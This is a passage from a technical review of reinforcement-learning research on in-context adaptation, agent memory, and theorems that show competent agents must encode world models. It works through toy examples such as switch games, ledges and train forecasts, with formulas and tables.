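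One condition is that the agent's actions should depend only on relevant differences in the record. When the switches' chances of giving a reward don't change, the order of the results is irrelevant, so sorting the record by reward shouldn't affect the next action. The other condition is that the agent shouldn't expect its action probabilities to rise or fall on average. In the noisy switch game, the probability of A starts at 60%. Pressing left has a 56% chance of raising it to 86% and a 44% chance of lowering it to 27%, so the average is still 60%. A Thompson sampler's chance of pressing left must also average out to its current value.

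The trained transformers failed the tests of relevance in every setting, and the versions that could also predict rewards failed nearly all the tests for drift. Even so, one version earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Chen and colleagues then built a transformer that ignores order by design. It passed the sorting test, but its behavior still changed when they replaced individual rewards without changing the relevant totals.

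These failures are stronger evidence against the claim that the transformers are exact Thompson samplers than against the claim that they adapt well. Most of the tests used 5,000 environments or simulated continuations, enough to detect deviations too small to affect the score much. A Bayes-optimal player would also fail the drift test, since it always presses left first but has a 44% chance of pressing right next.

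General-purpose language models provide weaker evidence of in-context reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six small and mid-sized models records of earlier attempts at programming problems, along with each attempt's score. They then reversed the scores or replaced them with random ones. Performance improved in 147 of the 360 model-problem pairs, but the improvement depended on correct scores in only 14 of them.

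In a separate experiment with one model, just showing it earlier programs raised the share of answers that repeated one of them from 16% to 34%. The models could evidently use the context, but mostly by imitating it. A model can therefore improve as its context grows without learning from the rewards which actions work.

### Uncertainty left over from training

In the switch game, the agent needs memory because the observations don't reveal the environment. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can need memory even when the observations contain everything relevant, because an agent trained on too few environments may not have learned how to interpret them.

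Ghosh and colleagues use the example of a guessing game with pictures of clothes. The agent sees one picture and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses a point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. The picture determines the label, so an agent that could read every picture perfectly would need no memory. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it kept making the same guess.

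Suppose that, given its training, the agent should assign a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a pullover. If it always guesses "shirt", it has a 40% chance of being wrong 20 times, so it loses 8 points on average. If it instead tries the labels in order from most to least likely, it loses nothing on a shirt, 1 point on a coat and 2 on a pullover, for an average loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points.

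An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by choosing at random. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $1/\pi(y)-1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct. Minimising the average over the labels gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}$$

In the example, the agent should guess "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "pullover" 19%. It then loses about 1.7 points on average, much less than an agent that keeps repeating its most likely guess, but over three times as much as one that remembers its earlier guesses.

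Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, and here the hidden part is which of the environments consistent with the training data is the true one. Each episode of this imaginary problem takes place in a single environment drawn from the posterior given the training data, $p(e \mid D)$. If the prior is right, an agent's average score in this problem equals its expected score at test time. The best policy generally uses memory, because what happens during the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

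Adding memory may not be enough to produce this behaviour. Once a network labels every training picture correctly at the first attempt, it gets no more practice at second guesses. By contrast, in Ortega and colleagues' argument, the training games keep the agent uncertain, so adapting earns a reward. This is one reason the variety of training environments matters as well as the amount of training.

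Ghosh and colleagues also built a method that allows for the uncertainty. They trained four policies on different random selections of 200 game levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them so that the agent could still take any action that one policy favoured. On new levels, this beat a standard method in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. The result supports taking uncertainty into account, but the policies had no memory, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents should adapt during a level.

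An agent doesn't need to adapt if one fixed policy is optimal in every possible environment, but it may need to if that policy is optimal only in almost all of them. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of environments and loses 200 points per step in the rest. Over ten steps, an agent that always takes the action loses about 10 points on average. An agent that tries it once and continues only if it earned a point gains about 8.

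### Tests that randomise the dynamics

Researchers often train robots in simulators that vary hidden physical properties, such as mass or friction, from one episode to the next. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) notes that policies without access to these properties learn behaviour that works well on average but is often suboptimal in particular environments.

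Such simulators also serve as tests of whether agents can infer hidden properties. However, an agent may not need its history to do well on them. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much better one could predict the next state if one knew the environment as well as the current state and action:

$$I(e;\, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}\right]$$

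They call this quantity predictive headroom. If it is zero, the environment's identity adds nothing to a prediction from the current state and action.

They measured it in three simple environments. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a small walled grid. In Resistance, each action has a hidden chance of failing. In Attractor, a hidden force pulls a moving point towards one of four places. Smirnov and colleagues collected 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting, and calculated how much the hidden property mattered in three ways:

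| Environment | Reference states, all cases weighted by the prior | Visited states, all cases weighted by the prior | Visited states, cases weighted by how often they lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The last column is the estimated headroom. A value of 0.871 means that knowing the wind would multiply the probability assigned to the actual next state by a geometric average of about 2.4. For a value of 0.077, the factor is 1.08.

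The headroom is low for different reasons. In Resistance, the hidden property has little effect on most predictions. In Wind it has a large effect, but the wind pushes the agent to one side of the grid, so the agent's position reveals much of what it would otherwise have to infer from its history. Walls also block some of the wind's effects. In Attractor, position and velocity reveal the direction of the pull.

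To check this explanation, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals without changing the wind. Doing this every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and doing it every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, randomising position alone raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the point's velocity still gave evidence about the force. Resetting the velocity to zero as well raised the headroom to 0.473.

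These experiments suggest two ways an agent without memory could pass a test meant to require memory. The hidden property may barely affect the situations the agent meets, so one fixed way of acting works in all of them. Or the current state may reveal the property, so the agent can respond to its particular environment without remembering anything. It still uses information specific to its situation, but that information is stored in the environment rather than in the agent.

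Smirnov and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they haven't shown that a memoryless agent would score well in these environments. A trained agent would also visit different states from one acting at random. Headroom also doesn't measure what matters for reward. A hidden wind could greatly change where an agent lands without changing its best action, while a tiny difference in the dynamics could determine whether it falls off a cliff. A more direct check would be to train agents with and without memory on the same environments and compare their scores.

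## What competence at many goals implies about a policy

Experiments on particular networks can't show what every competent agent must have in common. Several theorems address this by assuming that an agent performs well and deriving what its behaviour must reveal about the environment. The oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that successful control requires a model, and inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

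### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system is in some state $S$, the regulator responds with $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability. A heater makes a room comfortable on cold days and hot on mild ones. Without it, the room is chilly on cold days and comfortable on mild ones. If a regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to use the heater, the room is comfortable half the time, chilly a quarter of the time and hot the remaining quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the regulator runs the heater only on cold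 days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes such responses. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, which is why Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system.

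However, the function $h$ can give the same response to every state. Suppose the building also has an air conditioner that can freeze the room in any weather. A regulator that always runs it achieves zero entropy without responding to the weather. In *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2024) points out that the theorem allows such constant regulators and argues that it isn't sensible to call them models.

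Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a predictable outcome can be a bad one. A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage. Wentworth, who wrote the post, replied that you can define an outcome variable whose entropy falls as utility rises, so minimising entropy can stand in for maximising utility. But a better standard wouldn't exclude constant policies, since if one heater setting is best in all weathers, the best regulator can leave the heater on that setting.

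*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) raises two further problems. Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied the state would count as a model. The theorem also shows only that an optimal regulator behaves like one that works out the state and then acts on it, not that it does this internally. Wentworth's repaired version also requires the regulator to prepare for many possible tasks.

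### Either-or goals that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues also require competence at many tasks, and they use a much stricter definition of a model. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the current state and has at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes the traps that cause trouble for learning agents, as well as a platform level where a broken vase stays broken.

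The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, $n$, is the number of steps in it. A goal can also be a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

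The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy for each goal:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues require this for every goal up to depth $n$ and assume the agent's choices involve no randomness.

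The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on a probability. Suppose the character is in a high-jump level where it reaches a three-tile ledge nine times in ten, and it can always climb down to try again. The agent can either press left first and then reach the ledge at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or press right first and then reach it more than $k$ times in ten attempts. The goal prescribes the jump, so the agent can't miss on purpose. Its only important decision is the first press:

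| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | right |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | right |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left when $k$ reaches nine. An observer who knows that the agent is competent, but knows nothing about the jump, can divide nine by ten and estimate the chance of success at 0.9. The agent doesn't need to be optimal for this to work. In this example, any agent with a failure rate below about 46% has to switch at the same point, because one option is much more likely than the other at both eight and nine.

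Richens and colleagues prove that this method can recover every transition probability $P$ of the environment with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the initial press adds one. For $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.18/18} = 0.1$. For a bound of 0.01, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 2,001, which contain a thousand attempts.

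Even when an agent has a failure rate of 0.9, goals of depth 181 are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1. Rare events are harder to recover. If a jump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, the error bound at depth 21 with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0105, roughly ten times the probability of the accident. The agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the requirement. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with modest goals or abilities need to learn only the more common transitions.

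Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and argue that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free agents are trained without an explicit predictive model, and they present their theorem partly as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one. The theorem rules out an agent that is competent at all these goals but whose policy carries no accurate information about the transition probabilities. A model-free agent could still acquire that information during training.

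### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices among goals.

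With goals up to depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. Extending the goals to depth 600 reduced these errors to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably came mostly from what the agents had failed to learn. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03.

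Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that each goal's failure rate is limited. The method still worked because the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for applying the method to real agents, since few will be competent at everything.

However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit model from their data and plan with it. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of extraction, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

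### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the agent's goal is to be on the ledge after its next action. If it jumps, an observer can infer that jumping is at least as likely to succeed as any other action. But it would jump whether the chances of success were 90% for jumping and 10% for walking, or 2% and 1%.

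The proof considers environments where all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't narrow down any single transition probability at all, even by watching a perfect agent pursue every possible immediate goal.

Longer goals reveal more because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes as well as different actions. An agent that prefers the goal of nine or fewer successes in ten attempts to the goal of all ten reveals something about the probability of success. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect agents with longer-term goals to have more detailed models, which agrees with the general idea behind Ruthenis's account of planning.

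### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that acts partly at random might seem able to avoid learning these probabilities. In the ledge example, it could toss a coin for the first press. It would then pick each option with probability 0.5, so its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible. Its failure rate would therefore be at most 0.5, and its first press would reveal nothing.

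Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that this escape works only for failure rates of 0.5 or more. A better agent must favour the more likely option whenever the difference is large enough. The observer looks for the point where the agent's preferred first press changes. With $N$ attempts, the error is then at most

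$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the same ledge and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for an agent that randomises is about 0.27 with ten attempts and 0.014 with a thousand. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.01. Randomising can hide some of the information, but it hides less as the goals get longer.

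Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the state, but the proof doesn't require the agent to infer it. If the screen is always blank, the agent can choose its first press and then press buttons at random. Given unlimited time, the character will reach the foot of the ledge and jump there as many times as the goal requires. As Cifuentes points out, the agent can achieve a goal without realising it.

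To make the right first press, the agent still needs a policy that reflects the chance of reaching the ledge. So the extracted model describes the rules of the environment, not the character's current position. An agent could satisfy the theorem without any belief state about hidden positions, even though such a belief state is usually a large part of a situational model.

The result also depends on defining success by the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes suspects that the theorem might also fail if agents were penalized for taking too long, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

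The original proof uses complicated goals. With ten attempts, the two sides of the bet together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes shows that goals with two sequences are enough, such as a run of successes on one side and a run of failures on the other.

With a success rate of 0.9, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 10.9%, and the chance of 22 is 9.8%. An optimal agent would therefore bet on 21 successes over a failure on a single attempt, which has a 10% chance, but would prefer the failure to 22 successes. These two choices place the success rate between about 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error of this method falls roughly as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the bound from the original theorem falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An agent's choices can therefore reveal an accurate model using a much smaller and simpler set of goals than Richens and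 colleagues assumed.

### What an optimal policy for one reward reveals

Most agents in this field learn to maximise a single reward and don't take instructions about betting on ledges. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer learns from the policy of such an agent. They consider an environment with $n$ states ($n$ no longer means depth) and $m$ actions. The agent sees the state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. The observer knows which states bring more reward but starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities, and then learns which policy is optimal.

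There are $m^n$ such policies, since the agent can choose any of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. If one policy is optimal in an environment, we can make any other policy optimal by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where they differ. The other policy then has exactly the results that the first one had. The swap is reversible and doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments.

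Ties between policies are so rare that they have zero probability under this prior. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original volume, which amounts to

$$I(\text{environment};\, \text{optimal policy}) = \log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

The answer is the same for any reward that depends only on the state, as long as the states don't all have the same reward. It holds whether the reward is discounted, averaged or totaled over a finite time, though the one-step case needs a minor condition on the starting state.

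With 20 states and five actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the policy carries about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 free transition numbers, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 probabilities that must add up to one. Specifying one number from 100 equally likely values would take about 6.6 bits, so 46 bits would cover only about seven of the 1,900. An optimal policy for one reward therefore reveals very little of the environment, whereas an agent that is competent at the betting goals reveals approximate values for all 1,900 numbers.

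An agent that maximises reward over a single step can also carry these 46 bits. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because the bits can consist entirely of comparisons between actions. The policy rules out every environment where another action would have been better in some state, even though it doesn't narrow down any one probability by itself.

The same swap also implies that every fixed policy of this kind has the same average score under the uniform prior. An agent that relied on this prior and knew nothing else about its environment would therefore have no reason to prefer one such policy to another. With 20 states and five actions, a policy chosen in advance has about a one in 95 trillion chance of being optimal.

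A policy that isn't optimal can still be good, so the agent would do better than this tiny chance suggests. When the agent has one step to reach a particular state, a policy chosen from the uniform prior succeeds 5% of the time on average. An agent that knows the environment and picks the best of the five actions succeeds about 11% of the time.

Harwood and colleagues extend their result to other priors that stay the same when one relabels the actions. Real prior knowledge usually lacks this symmetry. For example, a player who expects the jump button to make the character jump has a prior that treats the buttons differently, so some policies are more likely to be optimal than others. The optimal policy then generally carries less information, because an observer with the same prior could partly predict it.

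When a prior is good enough to act on, good behaviour reveals little that the prior didn't already imply. In the switch game, learning the correct switch provides 0.97 bits if left is correct with probability 0.6, but only 0.08 bits if that probability is 0.99. In the second case, a player who always pressed left without looking at the results would have an expected score of 9.9 out of 10 in the noiseless game.

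The calculation assumes the policy is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies, policies with memory and environments with hidden states to future work, so it isn't known how quickly the 46 bits shrink when an agent is allowed a few mistakes.

### Whether the agent uses the extracted model

None of these theorems shows that an agent uses the model that an observer can extract. An outsider may learn more from an agent's responses than the agent itself works out, as with the look-up table for tic-tac-toe. For example, an agent could have a ten-row table for the ledge goals, with "press right" in the rows for $k$ from zero to eight and "press left" in the row for nine. An observer can recover the probability 0.9 from this table, but the agent only looks up a row.

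Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that they prove the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. The published conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), has "need" in its title where the other version has "contain". Readers could take either word to mean that the agent consults a model, which neither version proves.

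A policy can "contain" a model in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, someone who knows that the policy is competent can calculate the transition probabilities from it. The theorem by Richens and colleagues establishes this. In a stronger sense, the probabilities are stored somewhere inside the agent, as a number or a pattern of activity. In the strongest sense, the agent also uses that stored information to choose its actions, so changing the information would change the agent's behaviour in the corresponding way.

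Richens and colleagues argue that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so the model must be encoded there too. This is true of the network's activity across all the goals together, but its activity while pursuing a single goal might contain little more than the next button to press. The table shows how the information could be spread over many responses without appearing as a probability in any of them.

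As with Altair's tables, the obstacle is size. To cover every number of attempts from one to a thousand, the table would need 500,500 rows for this ledge alone. An agent could replace them all with the number 0.9 and a rule for working out which side of a bet is more likely. Even a smaller compression leads towards a model, since shortening the ten-row table to "press right until $k$ is nine" stores the estimate, multiplied by ten. But this argument is about efficient storage, and the theorems place no limit on memory.

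The result is still more informative than describing an agent as if it had beliefs. Richens and colleagues contrast it with Leonard Savage's theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment, and one might even be able to assign beliefs and goals to an agent that acts at random. But the probabilities recovered from a competent agent must be close to the true ones, so its policy has to depend on facts about its environment, however it stores them.

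Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, give the observer a larger role. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original setting. But they prove a similar result, that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model of its environment. This interpretation may help predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't establish what mechanism produces the behaviour.

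An agent can also know more than its behaviour reveals. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, its failure rate may be too high for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that examining its internal activity might then reveal a model that their method misses.

### Competence in an environment the agent already knows

All these results concern one fixed environment. The agent's failure rate is relative to the best policy for that environment, so the agent is judged against one that already knows the rules. This standard applies from the first action, which is the only one that matters in the ledge goals, so the agent has to know the chance of a successful jump before it makes one.

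This is a very demanding standard for an agent that has just arrived in a new level. In the earlier mix of 70% low-jump and 30% high-jump levels, attempts at the ledge succeed with probability 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Suppose the attempts are independent and the agent must bet on whether more than five out of ten will succeed. Relying on the prior, it should bet that at most five will, which wins 70% of the time overall. But in a high-jump level this bet wins only 0.16% of the time, while the best policy for that level wins 99.8% of the time. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore has a failure rate of more than 0.99 in that level.

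If the agent could make one test jump before betting, it would do much better. After a success, the probability of a high jump rises to 79%, so the agent should bet on more than five. In a high-jump level, it would make the right bet nine times in ten. The theorem doesn't apply to this kind of competence, because the goals give the agent no chance to learn before it bets.

An agent that trains and acts in a single level can meet the standard without identifying anything during play. Its environment class has only one member, so an accurate prior already contains the right jump height, and its generic model is correct about the rules of that level. Training can store this knowledge in fixed weights. The theorems show that the policy must contain this knowledge, but they can't show that the agent must work out which environment it is in.

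## What competence across different environments requires

When levels differ and an agent doesn't know which one comes next, it can learn what is particular to the current level only from what it observes or what someone tells it. Several theorems describe what the agent must then remember and what it must already understand about how environments can change.

### Remembering before the task is known

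In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth's repair of the theorem depends on the order in which information arrives. The regulator first observes some data $X$ about a system $S$. Its memory is limited, so it stores only a summary $M$. It then receives more information, $Y$, and has to choose its response using only $M$ and $Y$. Wentworth describes $Y$ as determining which game the regulator plays. Since the regulator doesn't know the game when it decides what to store, it must keep whatever any of the possible games might require.

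For example, suppose a player has tested its jump and will next face a ledge. If every ledge is three tiles high, the player only has to remember whether it can clear three tiles. If the next ledge could be any height, the player has to remember how high it can jump.

The same thing happens with probabilities in the noisy switch game. After nine results, the net evidence has ten possible values, but a player with one press left only needs to know which switch is more likely to be correct. Now replace that press with a choice between a fixed payment and a ticket worth one point if the environment is A. The player learns the size of the payment only after it has stored its memory. It should take the ticket if the probability of A is higher than the payment. That probability is about 86% when the net evidence is 1 and 99% when it is 3, so if the payment is 0.95, the player should take the payment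 in the first case and the ticket in the second. Nine possible payments, one between each neighbouring pair of probabilities, are enough to require the player to distinguish all ten values.

Wentworth's general argument works in both directions. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior over $S$, the best response to every $Y$ is the same for both, so a memory that distinguished them would waste space. If they lead to different posteriors, and the games are varied enough, the best responses differ in at least one game, so the regulator has to distinguish them. The smallest memory that allows optimal play therefore satisfies

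$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

It makes exactly the same distinctions as the posterior, however it encodes them. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal policy is unique, but argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

The theorem's other conditions matter more. If the player had no reason to save memory, it could remember all nine results in order, which would determine the posterior but also include information it didn't need. If it always played the same game, it might need to distinguish only two cases. The theorem also requires optimal play. A nearly optimal player could treat probabilities of 99% and 99.9% as the same, because confusing them would lower its score by less than a hundredth of a point.

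### Predictions as bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that only have to do well on average. These agents bet on what they will observe. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of results, such as jumping at a ledge and ending up on top of it. The agent predicts whether one of those results will occur, the actions take place whatever it predicted, and it wins the bet if it was right.

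Let $p$ be the probability of those results given the agent's history, and let the margin $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ be its distance from an even chance. Regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

When $p$ is 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent that always makes the worse bet then wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, which is three quarters less. When $p$ is close to 0.5, the worse bet wins almost as often as the better one, so an agent can have low regret without choosing correctly in such cases.

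Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about predictable results. If its average regret is 0.03 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.3, it can make the worse bet on at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75) = 8% of those tests.

To bet well, an agent must therefore remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different bets. Suppose the character is at the foot of a three-tile ledge, in the earlier mix of low-jump and high-jump levels. Its next attempt has about a 10% chance of success if it has already failed there twice, and about an 88% chance if it has succeeded twice. The screen looks the same in both cases. If the agent's memory is also the same, it must bet in the same way, or choose at random with the same probabilities. Its chances of making the worse bet in the two cases then add up to one, so it can reduce its errors after one history only by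 making more after the other.

Nayebi turns this into a lower bound on average regret. Let $q$ be the share of tests on which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\bar\delta \ge q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

The average is over tests and over pairs of histories that end in the same observation. With a margin of 0.3, $c(\gamma)$ is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If the agent merges such pairs on 20% of tests, its average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. Any agent with a lower average regret must merge them on fewer than 20% of tests.

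A corollary applies this to environments with several hidden regimes, such as high-jump and low-jump levels. If histories from different regimes require opposite bets, an agent can merge them on at most a fraction $2\bar\delta/c(\gamma)$ of tests. With an average regret of 0.015 and a margin of 0.3, that is 4%. So a competent agent must track which regime it is in, but only where the difference reverses a bet with a clear favourite. Nayebi compares the persistent internal variables that track regimes to emotions, which also influence many kinds of behaviour at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

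Even bets show only whether the agent should consider a result more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments where the best bet is the same on every test, although the probabilities differ. An observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice, as in the switch example, between betting on the result and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the observer uses $K$ lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15.

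### Returning to the same belief

An observer who can query the policy directly at any history can easily repeat questions of this kind. Otherwise, the observer has to bring the agent back to the same point each time. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (ICML 2026), Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment restarts after each episode, so the same history can occur again. They prove that an agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of what it will observe. Cifuentes's earlier theorem also covers hidden states, but it recovers how those states change, even if the agent can't see them at all.

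Waiting for an exact history to recur can take a very long time. Goyal and Yadav show that an observer can instead accept any history that leaves the agent with approximately the right belief. This adds a small, limited error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

The switch game shows why this helps. Suppose the environment is A and the player always presses left. Any particular sequence of seven successes and two failures occurs about once in 119 games, but all such sequences lead to the same posterior, and one of them occurs about once in three games.

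### Changes the agent is told about

An agent can also be competent across environments because someone tells it what has changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what such an agent must know. In their setup, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility $U$. Its decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines $U$. Forecasting the weather or diagnosing a patient fits this setup, but playing a level of a platform game doesn't.

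The changes they consider are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, one might fix a variable at some value, add a constant to it or flip it from true to false. They also allow mixtures, which apply different interventions with given probabilities. For every such change $\sigma$, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

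where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy for the changed environment. The agent may be at most $\delta$ worse than an agent that knows that environment.

Suppose a train is late on 80% of days, and a forecaster scores a point for correctly predicting whether it will be late. An observer who doesn't know the 80% figure tells the forecaster that, with probability $q$, the railway will make the train run on time. The chance of lateness becomes 0.8 × (1 − $q$), so an optimal forecaster switches from "late" to "on time" when $q$ passes 0.375. From that switch, the observer can calculate the original chance of lateness as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the forecaster's regret can be up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about 0.344 and 0.406, so the estimate would be between 0.76 and 0.84.

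Interventions on other variables reveal what causes what. The departure board usually shows a delay when the train is late. If the forecaster learns that someone has set the board to always show "on time", it should ignore the board, because changing the display doesn't make the train arrive on time. If it learns that someone has repaired a faulty signal that delays trains, it should expect fewer delays.

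Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, optimal policies for all these changes determine the complete causal graph and joint probability distribution of the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. If the agent has regret of up to $\delta$, an observer can still recover an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. When $\delta$ is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

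The agent in this theorem needs general knowledge of how the parts of the environment affect one another, but it doesn't have to discover which environment it is in, because it is told. Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that copes with unannounced changes must have at least as much causal knowledge, because it could handle announced changes too by ignoring the announcements. But it would also need other evidence of what has changed. A forecaster that can't tell whether the railway is forcing the train to run on time can't predict well in both cases.

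Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to tasks in which actions affect the environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it to such tasks in 2025.

### New environments and new goals

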